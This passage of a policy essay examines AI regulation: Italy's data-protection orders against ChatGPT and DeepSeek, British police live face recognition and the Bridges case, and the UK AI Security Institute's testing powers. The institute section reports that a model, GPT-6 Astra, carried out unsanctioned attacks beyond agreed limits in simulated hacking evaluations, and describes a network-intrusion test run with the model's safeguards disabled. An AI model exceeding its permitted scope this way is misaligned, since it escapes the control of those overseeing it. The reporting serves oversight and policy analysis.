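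OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depends on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. If a company has its main or only EU office in one member state, that state's regulator leads on data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. It founded an Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's emergency order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

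The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by that date. It had sent Ireland only the files on breaches that were still continuing. The judge disagreed for three main reasons:

- In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The opinion said it was "mainly" about continuing breaches, which the judge took to mean that it covered others as well.
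- Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the nature of each breach before it could tell which regulator had the power to act.
- Several authorities could end up handling parts of the same case. Other countries' regulators had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's comment *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says that in practice the Garante nevertheless lost on the merits. The Garante did lose the fine, but the judgment does not prove that OpenAI's conduct was legal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the breaches at ChatGPT's launch as difficult to contest, although its author had doubted whether the fine was proportionate. The fine was almost as large as the €20 million penalty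 against Clearview AI, a company that critics accuse of mass biometric surveillance.

The judge's rule is clear and fits the 2019 opinion, but it lets a company change regulators after being charged. How much that matters depends on whether the new regulator finishes the case.

A court of first instance made this ruling, which concerned only the November 2024 decision. No court appears to have ruled on the emergency order. That order had a stronger legal basis than the fine, because in March 2023 OpenAI had no lead authority to which the Garante could have passed the case.

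### The order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they trained their models. According to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*, they had 20 days to answer, but they replied the next day. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

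When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but people in Italy could still reach the website and registered users could log in. The Garante concluded that the GDPR applied, because it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. This reading was sound, since otherwise a company could escape the law by denying that it served a market it was still serving.

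The same day, the board ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites the inadequate reply, a privacy policy available only in English, an unclear legal basis, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. It calls the limit "definitive" but also says the Garante was acting urgently while it completed its investigation.

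As of August 2026, the Garante's web page for the order linked to no later decision, so the limit appears to remain in force. The limit may be hard to enforce against companies in China that do not accept that the law applies to them. It also covers only DeepSeek's own service, and anyone can download the company's open-weight models and run them without sending data to China.

### What made the ChatGPT order reversible

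| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the company first | None mentioned in the order | Yes, two days before |
| Who decided | The president; the board ratified nine days later | The full board |
| Stated breaches | Yes | Yes |
| List of remedies | Yes, 12 days after the order | None |
| Deadline for remedies | 30 April 2023 for the first seven | None |
| Right to go to court | Yes | Yes |
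| Result | Service back after four weeks | No later decision listed as of August 2026 |

Italy told OpenAI and DeepSeek which rules they had allegedly broken, and both could challenge their orders in court. But only OpenAI received a list of required changes, with a deadline and a commitment that ChatGPT could return once the company had made them. The later American order against Anthropic, like Italy's order against DeepSeek, included no such list.

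The list of requirements worked partly because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. DeepSeek said it had no interest in the Italian market, so a list might have achieved nothing. The Garante could still have published one with little effort, and it would have shown DeepSeek and any other company offering a similar service what compliance required.

### What the ban cost programmers

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists an unusual chance to measure how a ban affects productivity. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available, over four working days before the ban and four after it. If output changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

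The study found no significant change in Italian users' overall output, but they resolved fewer "issues", the bugs and requests that people list for a project. The chance that a user closed an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average rate.

Less experienced users, measured by account age, became slightly more productive. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The improvement in quality remains significant after correcting for testing many outcomes, but the evidence for higher output becomes weak. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with faulty code or simply distracting them, but the data cannot show which.

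An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), was much more negative. Its abstract said that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their work showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure should not be used to estimate the ban's effect on output.

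A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The results evidently depend on how researchers measure developers' work.

Many Italians looked for ways round the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The share of Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. These figures cover all internet users, and a search does not prove that anyone bypassed the block. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to normal after the ban.

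Kreitmeir and Raschky studied only four days of the ban and only public projects. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Nobody measured the effect on students, translators or small businesses. A ban on today's much stronger programming models would probably do more harm.

### Was the ChatGPT order proportionate?

#### Aim

Protecting children and personal data are both legitimate aims, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. The breach of 20 March also showed that the risk to users' privacy was real.

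#### Suitability

The order stopped OpenAI collecting more conversations from most people in Italy and kept out children who did not use a VPN. It did nothing about the personal data OpenAI had already used for training, and ChatGPT could still give a user in France false information about an Italian. The order still advanced both aims to some extent, which is enough here.

#### Milder measures

The Garante could have ordered the same repairs by a fixed date and let the service continue in the meantime. It had the power to do so, since its April conditions rested on a GDPR provision that lets regulators order compliance. It could also have stopped OpenAI from training on Italian conversations while letting ChatGPT keep answering questions, though this would not have protected children. The mildest option was a warning, which the Garante later issued to users of platforms such as Grok and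 ChatGPT about generating deepfakes from other people's voices or images (Garante Privacy, 2026).

The order's main stated reason for its breadth was that, without age checks, the Garante had to restrict everyone's data to protect children's. This explains why the Garante could not single out children on the first day, but not why it could not have told OpenAI to add an age check first.

The best defence of the order against ChatGPT is that a milder measure might not have worked as well. A company with no EU office might have let its lawyers respond slowly to a request. OpenAI offered to meet within four days of the order and satisfied the conditions within a month. The fine took 19 months, and a court overturned it.

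But a short deadline backed by the threat of suspension would have kept most of that pressure. The Garante also allowed ChatGPT to return with an age check that a child could pass by lying. If that was enough protection in late April, the Garante could have given OpenAI a week or two in March to add it while it kept its adult users. The order therefore probably fails the third question, though narrowly.

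#### Balance

The order also limited free expression and the freedom to do business, which the Italian article *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale* weighs against data protection. But the suspension lasted only four weeks, subscribers got refunds, and the measured losses to programmers were small or short-lived. In response to the order, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used people's data and gave them new ways to object. The benefits probably outweighed the harms, so the order would pass on this question if the milder alternatives had not already counted against it.

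### One authority acting alone

Critics also objected to the procedure. The Garante's rules let its president issue an order alone if there is no time to convene the board, but the order lapses unless the board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The lawyer Carlo Blengino complained in a message of 2 April that the ChatGPT order did not explain why the matter was so urgent (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). In another message, Blengino (2023) called such emergency measures useless, ineffective and harmful to Italy.

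Defenders can reply that emergency powers exist so that a regulator can act before a hearing. Waiting would have let OpenAI collect more data from people it had not properly informed. The company also got a hearing quickly, three days before the board ratified the order on 8 April.

Blengino was right about the missing explanation, however. ChatGPT had been available for four months and the data breach was ten days old. If a board of four could not have met within a day or two, the Garante should have explained why in the order. "Useless" is too strong, given what OpenAI changed. With DeepSeek, the Garante questioned the company first and the whole board made the decision, and it still acted within two days.

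Italy's decision to act alone also made protection uneven, since people in Austria, France and Spain had the same rights under the GDPR but kept access to ChatGPT. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help national authorities share information about their ChatGPT cases. When the Garante announced its charges in January 2024, it said it would take the task force's work into account (*Garante privacy e ChatGPT*, 2024).

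The larger change came the following month, when the Irish regulator became OpenAI's lead authority. It now normally decides cross-border cases against the company and must involve the other authorities. Italy can still act first in an emergency, but under Article 66 of the GDPR its measure can last at most three months, and it must tell the other authorities why it acted. The measure applies only in Italy, whereas a national restriction under the AI Act can extend to the whole EU if nobody objects.

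DeepSeek had no EU office and had not named a representative in the EU when the Garante acted. A company without an EU office has no lead authority, so each country's regulator can proceed against it separately.

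## Police use of live face recognition

Italy's orders stopped entire chatbot services, whereas the rules on police face recognition leave the software on sale but limit who may use it, where and against whom. In *Bridges*, the leading British case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The court faulted the force's policies and checks, which the force could improve, but did not condemn the technology itself.

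As people walk past a camera, live face recognition compares their faces with a list of people the police are looking for. Retrospective recognition searches a database of photographs after the event, for example to identify a shoplifter from a security video. A mistake in a live system can lead officers to stop an innocent person in the street within seconds. In a retrospective search, it can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

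### How the live system works

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes the process:

1. The police choose photographs for a watchlist, mostly from custody records, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers.
2. A camera films the street, and the software finds each face in the video and converts it in the same way.
3. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
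4. If a score reaches a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures.
5. If the officer agrees that they match, colleagues nearby may stop the person.

The police can change the threshold. A low one catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The force almost instantly deleted the facial data of anyone who did not match a watchlist, but kept the ordinary video for 31 days. On 21 December 2017, officers used a van to scan shoppers' faces in Queen Street, Cardiff, against a watchlist of 919 people, including everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests.

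### What the court decided in *Bridges*

Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, was in Queen Street that day and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, where the force used the cameras again. He challenged their use in court, lost in the lower court in 2019 and appealed on five grounds. The Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must have a legal basis clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could operate. One document allowed the force to list "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could point only to a description of the kinds of event where it had already used the system.

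**Data protection.** The force had to assess the risks to people's rights before it processed their data. In its assessment, it wrongly assumed that it was complying with the right to private life, so it failed to deal with the risks that came from the officers' wide discretion.

British public bodies must consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court stressed that it had seen no clear evidence of bias, but the force still had a duty to check.

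Bridges lost on a technical point about a policy document, because both uses of the cameras predated the law requiring the document. He also lost on proportionality. The lower court had found that the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges slight, and the Court of Appeal saw no error in this. His lawyers argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The court replied that Bridges had complained only about his own treatment, and that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because other people experience it too.

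That reply is the weakest part of the judgment. Being scanned once may matter little, but many people object to mass scanning because it ends anonymity in public places, and a court cannot assess that loss by considering one pedestrian at a time. The judges did accept that counting the effect on everyone scanned might be right in a challenge to a general policy. They did not consider whether a milder measure, such as a shorter watchlist, would have worked, because Bridges's lawyers did not argue the point on appeal.

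The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and the force did not appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

### Why the maker's secrecy mattered

The software came from the Japanese company NEC. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that face recognition can make more mistakes with groups that are poorly represented in its training data. An NEC employee replied that the company trained its software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. But the company would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive, so Jain could not say whether the software was biased.

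The Court of Appeal thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their duty to check. The force could not hand that duty to a supplier or rely on the supplier's assurances. A public body that buys AI therefore needs a contract that lets it test the product, or another way to get the evidence.

The force also argued in its defence that an officer reviewed every alert, but the court answered that people misidentify faces too. The force submitted an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Almost all the people wrongly flagged were white, and the officer concluded that there was no bias. But the officer did not know how many people of each racial group had walked past. If nearly everyone in the crowd was white, the software could have been much less accurate for black people and still have produced those figures.

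The force could not supply the missing numbers because it had deleted the data of everyone who did not match. Deletion protected the public's privacy but made it impossible to check for bias using data from ordinary deployments. The police instead needed a test with volunteers whose identity and ethnicity they already knew.

### The independent tests of live systems

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran such a test for the police in London and South Wales. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, mostly film extras and police cadets, walked repeatedly through the crowds at five real police operations (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The laboratory later replayed the video through a newer version of NEC's software. To make rare errors easier to detect, it used a watchlist of 178,000 custody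 photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women.

The table shows results from one set of camera settings. The third column gives the error rate adjusted to a watchlist of 10,000, close to the size London's police had used. The last column gives the number of volunteers whom the software wrongly matched to anyone on the full watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts, 10,000-face watchlist | Volunteers wrongly matched (of 111 black, 98 Asian, 170 white) |
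|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Under 1 in 25,000 passers-by | None |
| 0.62 | 82% | Under 1 in 25,000 | 1 black |
| 0.60 | 85% | About 1 in 7,000 | 4 black, 2 Asian |
| 0.58 | 88% | About 1 in 3,700 | 11 black, 4 Asian |
| 0.56 | 94% | About 1 in 1,500 | 22 black, 8 Asian, 3 white |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 helped the system find more wanted people, but it made false alerts almost five times as common and the difference between ethnic groups statistically significant. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60, at which the study rated the system "equitable". That rating should be read with care, because the study also used the word where a difference was too small to be statistically significant. None of the six people wrongly matched at 0.60 was white, although white people made up 45% of the walks past the cameras. Six people are too few to prove a bias or rule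 one out.

The National Physical Laboratory has since tested another live system with the same videos. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55, on that product's own scale. At 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate of false alerts was about 1 in 375 for black women, compared with 1 in 1,900 for all volunteers. The laboratory judged that setting not equitable. The estimate is rough, because all the errors involved only ten volunteers, but it shows that a police force can make an acceptable system unfair by lowering the threshold.

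This kind of testing avoids the problem of trade secrecy, because the laboratory did not need NEC's training data to measure how often the software was wrong about each group. But the police commissioned the tests, and all the evidence comes from five sunny days in 2022 because the tests reused the same videos. The tests also left out the officers who review the alerts.

### How a low error rate produces many false alerts

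National police guidance suggests that live systems should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. On the busiest day of the 2022 test, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras in Oxford Street. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the system would have produced about 38 false alerts that day.

Suppose that 20 people in that crowd were on the watchlist and the system recognised 89% of them, the study's main result at 0.60. It would have produced about 18 correct alerts, so roughly two-thirds of all alerts would have been wrong. Innocent passers-by vastly outnumber wanted people, so false alerts for even a tiny share of them can outnumber the correct alerts. At the error rate that accompanied the 89% figure, about 1 in 6,000, there would have been six false alerts, a quarter of the total.

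London's police report a much better record. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, only 10 of the police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false. The laboratory's estimates would suggest far more false alerts over a year of regular use, so the force may have had better software or stricter settings than those tested. Alert records cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

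### Retrospective searches

British police also search the photographs in the Police National Database, using software from another company, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software with still pictures of the same volunteers (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). That test did not measure the accuracy of the live systems.

At a threshold of 0.8, the system wrongly matched 0.04% of white volunteers, 4.0% of Asian volunteers and 5.5% of black volunteers when they were not in the database. For black women the figure was 9.9%. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the share of correct matches fell from 99% to 92%.

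Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council had already raised the threshold to reduce bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were probably correct, especially since real crime-scene images are often worse than the laboratory's photographs, but forces could not tell how many from the number of leads alone.

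The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that training and human checks protect the public from the bias, but the department still asked the police inspectorate to investigate. A binding limit on errors for each ethnic group would have made it harder for the chiefs' council to go back to the old setting.

### The AI Act's ban and its exceptions

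Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to British police, takes a stricter approach. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places unless the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
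- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a national law that allows the use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific people they are looking for. A court or an independent authority must normally decide beforehand that the use is necessary and proportionate, taking account of how long it will last, what area it will cover and whom it will target. In an emergency, the police can start first but must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

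The Queen Street operation would almost certainly have failed these conditions, because its watchlist included everyone suspected of any crime in the area. Before scanning, the police would have had to reduce the list to suspects in serious crimes and persuade a judge that scanning a shopping street was necessary to find them. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal ruled more than two and a half years after the scan.

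The Act allows retrospective searches but classes them as high-risk. From December 2027, police looking for a particular suspect will generally need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours.

Restricting the software's use in this way is easier to justify under the proportionality test than banning it, because police can still use it to find an abducted child. But someone has to supervise every operation, because a regulator cannot tell from the software whether an officer has added a shoplifter to a list meant for murderers. A ban is easier to enforce because the regulator can check whether the product is on sale.

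### The challenge to London's police

Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London in 2024 after a live face recognition system wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the live face recognition policy that London's Metropolitan Police had adopted in September 2024.

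The claimants argued that the policy still gave officers too much discretion over where, when and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court rejected this argument on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy complied with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). The court also said that the risk of race discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants planned to appeal.

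The ruling addressed only a narrow challenge. As CMS points out, the claimants did not argue that live face recognition was unlawful in itself or that the police had no power to use it. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says that this left significant questions unanswered. Together, the two judgments let a police force write the rules for its own surveillance if those rules are clear enough, and neither requires Parliament to decide how much surveillance is acceptable.

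### Benefits and objections

The police justify live face recognition mainly by the arrests it leads to. London's live alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests, according to POST. The cameras can search a crowd for thousands of people, which an officer with a folder of photographs could not do. They can also help find missing or vulnerable people, and most passers-by experience no delay. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that face recognition helps to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

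These figures are reasonable evidence that the technology is useful, but they do not show how many of those people the police would have caught without it. A better test would compare similar areas with and without the cameras and measure the officers' time in both.

Civil-liberties groups object to live face recognition even when it is accurate. Big Brother Watch (2023) calls it "suspicionless mass surveillance" that turns people into "walking ID cards". It also took the 2023 test to confirm race and sex bias that police could only reduce, not remove, through their choice of settings. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the test as independent scrutiny but wanted more work on fairness and accountability.

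Strict thresholds and regular testing can help the police answer the complaint about bias, but not the complaint about mass surveillance, because even a perfect system would check everyone who walked past. Prompt deletion helps, but a later government or police chief could change the rules that require it. The case for live recognition is therefore strongest for a short operation to find someone dangerous, and much weaker for routine scanning for minor offenders.

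### The planned law

The government consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026 and responded on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) reports support for a specific law but disagreement over what it should contain. The government intends to give police and other public bodies defined powers and duties. It would also create an independent body to combine and expand existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. That would fill a gap, since the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no enforcement powers at the time of *Bridges*.

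EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the Police Reform Bill would contain the new rules for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The commissioner who now oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. Campaigners still call live recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

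Parliament could settle the most important questions in the bill itself by listing the crimes that justify a live scan, requiring independent approval beforehand and setting a maximum error rate for every ethnic group. If it leaves these questions to later codes, the police and the Home Office will keep much of the discretion that the Court of Appeal found too broad in *Bridges*.

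## The British Parliament and the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few government bodies that test frontier models before release, but no British law requires developers to allow this. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models, and the new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. No such law has followed, as Rough points out. Two parliamentary committees called for new powers in autumn 2026. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing.

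### What the institute does

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

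The AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release. In a 2025 statement on the UK Parliament website, a minister promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with Britain's allies. The institute can download open-weight models without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to access a closed model before release or to run one without its safeguards.

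At a summit in November 2023, companies agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The following year, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some of the models, and asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Access seems to have improved since. In a May 2026 debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. But "engaged with" could mean a month with the full model or a few days with the public version.

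The institute publishes reports on individual models and wider trends, and advises both the government and developers, but it is not a regulator. The blogger oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it cannot make a company cooperate and would have no power to respond if it found a serious risk. In *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, answered an MP's question about statutory powers with the government's view that existing regulators were best placed to control most AI systems at the point of use. That works fairly well for a tool that reads hospital scans, because a medical regulator can examine it, but it leaves nobody in charge of a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

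### Two evaluations of OpenAI's models

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Designers often plant a weakness in a range for the attacker to find, but the designers of this one, called Zero Energy, built a company network, reviewed its security and deliberately left no way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

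OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts with no human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem halted its last run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute included for comparison, failed every time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 only in June.

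The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the test shows roughly what someone who had got past the model's filters could do with it against a company that failed to notice an intruder for five hours. It does not show that an ordinary customer could break into a bank. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, still told them to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

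An earlier test shows the limits of the institute's influence more clearly. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the institute gave the model hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside the agreed limits. Another AI system simulated the environment, so no real systems were at risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI alone decided to release the model. That decision may have been reasonable, since the institute had turned off the classifiers that are supposed to block such attacks, but no public body had to agree that those classifiers were good enough.

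### *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises Reynolds's department, published its first report on AI safety on 18 November. It is chaired by Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, and seven of its 11 members belong to the governing party. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute as a centre of expertise but identifies ten gaps in the rules around it:

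- **Testing.** Britain has no legal power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release and no duty to report incidents.
- **Restriction.** It has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak, no authority can halt a model's deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo.
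- **Redress.** Rules on liability and compensation are inadequate, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee makes recommendations on all ten.

#### Access, verification and evidence

The committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to new models before release. A statutory power of access would matter most if relations with a developer broke down, for instance after an unwelcome report.

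The committee treats independent verification as a separate need from access to models, because access does little to show whether a company's account of its own safety work is true. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that Parliament should also decide who chooses and pays the verifiers.

The institute now has to find a danger and then persuade the company to act on it. Under a duty to produce evidence before release, the company would have to show why it considered the model safe enough. This is normal for medicines but harder for AI, because testers do not agree on what would count as adequate proof. A badly written duty could therefore reward companies for long documents more than for safe models.

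#### The power to stop a release

The committee also points out that nothing guarantees action when the institute and a developer assess a model differently. If the institute concludes that a model could help criminals shut down a water company, and the developer answers that its filters are sufficient, the developer currently decides whether to act. The committee calls for powers to restrict or halt deployment in such cases.

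Such a power needs limits, which the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lacked. A British law could copy the chance to repair, the time limits and the fast hearing in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress. With those limits, a power to stop would be easier to defend as proportionate than the informal pressure a government has to use without it.

#### Open-weight models

The committee is particularly concerned about open-weight models from China, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Any safeguards therefore have to be in place before the models are published.

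However, Britain has no authority over a Chinese laboratory that posts its weights on a website. A British law could apply only to companies that host such models in Britain or build products from them. Too broad a law could also do harm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that open-source software had let a child with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer write programs at almost no cost, and he hoped for the same in AI. The transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), published under the committee's earlier name. Extra checks make sense for open models that can do serious damage, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy, but testers are scarce, and checking the small models that most students and start-ups need would be a poor use of their time.

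#### Why the institute should not be the regulator

The committee says the institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and that the government must protect both. This is a good reason to give enforcement to another body. An engineer at OpenAI will speak less freely to a tester who can fine the company. Researchers who want to study models may not want to spend time preparing legal cases. Britain separates the two jobs in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines.

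The institute and the regulator would never be completely separate, because a regulator with few testers of its own would rely on the institute's findings. Companies would soon realise that what they showed the institute could be used against them. The law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to send their safety evidence straight to the regulator, which could then consult the institute only about methods or disputed results.

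#### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The committee gives the government, rather than either body, the final say on how much danger the public should accept. The government would be "accountable to Parliament" and informed by researchers. For that accountability to mean much, ministers would have to publish the thresholds, because MPs cannot hold a minister to a limit they have never seen.

The report also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, on the grounds that no single approach is sufficient. It argues that these measures would help the economy because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, equivalent to as much as £38 billion of extra output a year. The link between trust and adoption is plausible, but the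 estimate concerns AI's effect on productivity and does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House, had reported two months earlier on a wider range of harms. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and face recognition in public places. It concludes that existing law is "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinates the regulators.

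The committee's main complaint is that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so developers can pass liability to customers who know much less about the product. In *Bridges*, for instance, the police had to answer for a possible bias in software whose maker would not disclose its training data. The committee wants everyone in the supply chain to have duties that depend on their position in it and how serious the risk is. If an employer bought a program for ranking job applicants, the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapted it for recruitment and the employer would each have to check for the problems they could detect.

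The Joint Committee on Human Rights explains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators also lack the power to test a system before it goes on sale or to prevent its release. The committee recommends prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and lighter rules for low-risk uses such as shopping. It would ban some practices, including subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details. Rijo (2026) adds in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread, very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

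Prior approval would go further than the EU's AI Act, which relies mostly on self-assessment. It would protect people before they lose a job or a benefit. But it would require far more assessors than Britain is likely to have, and a long queue could keep useful systems out of hospitals. The committee would do better to begin with a few uses, such as policing and benefits, and add others as capacity grows.

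One independent body would write codes of practice, monitor harms, punish breaches and act as the central contact for people with concerns. That would help someone who suspects an algorithm rejected them but does not know whether to complain to the data-protection or the equality regulator. The body could not know as much about medicine as the medical regulator does, so it would have to work with specialist regulators rather than replace them.

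### How a select committee works

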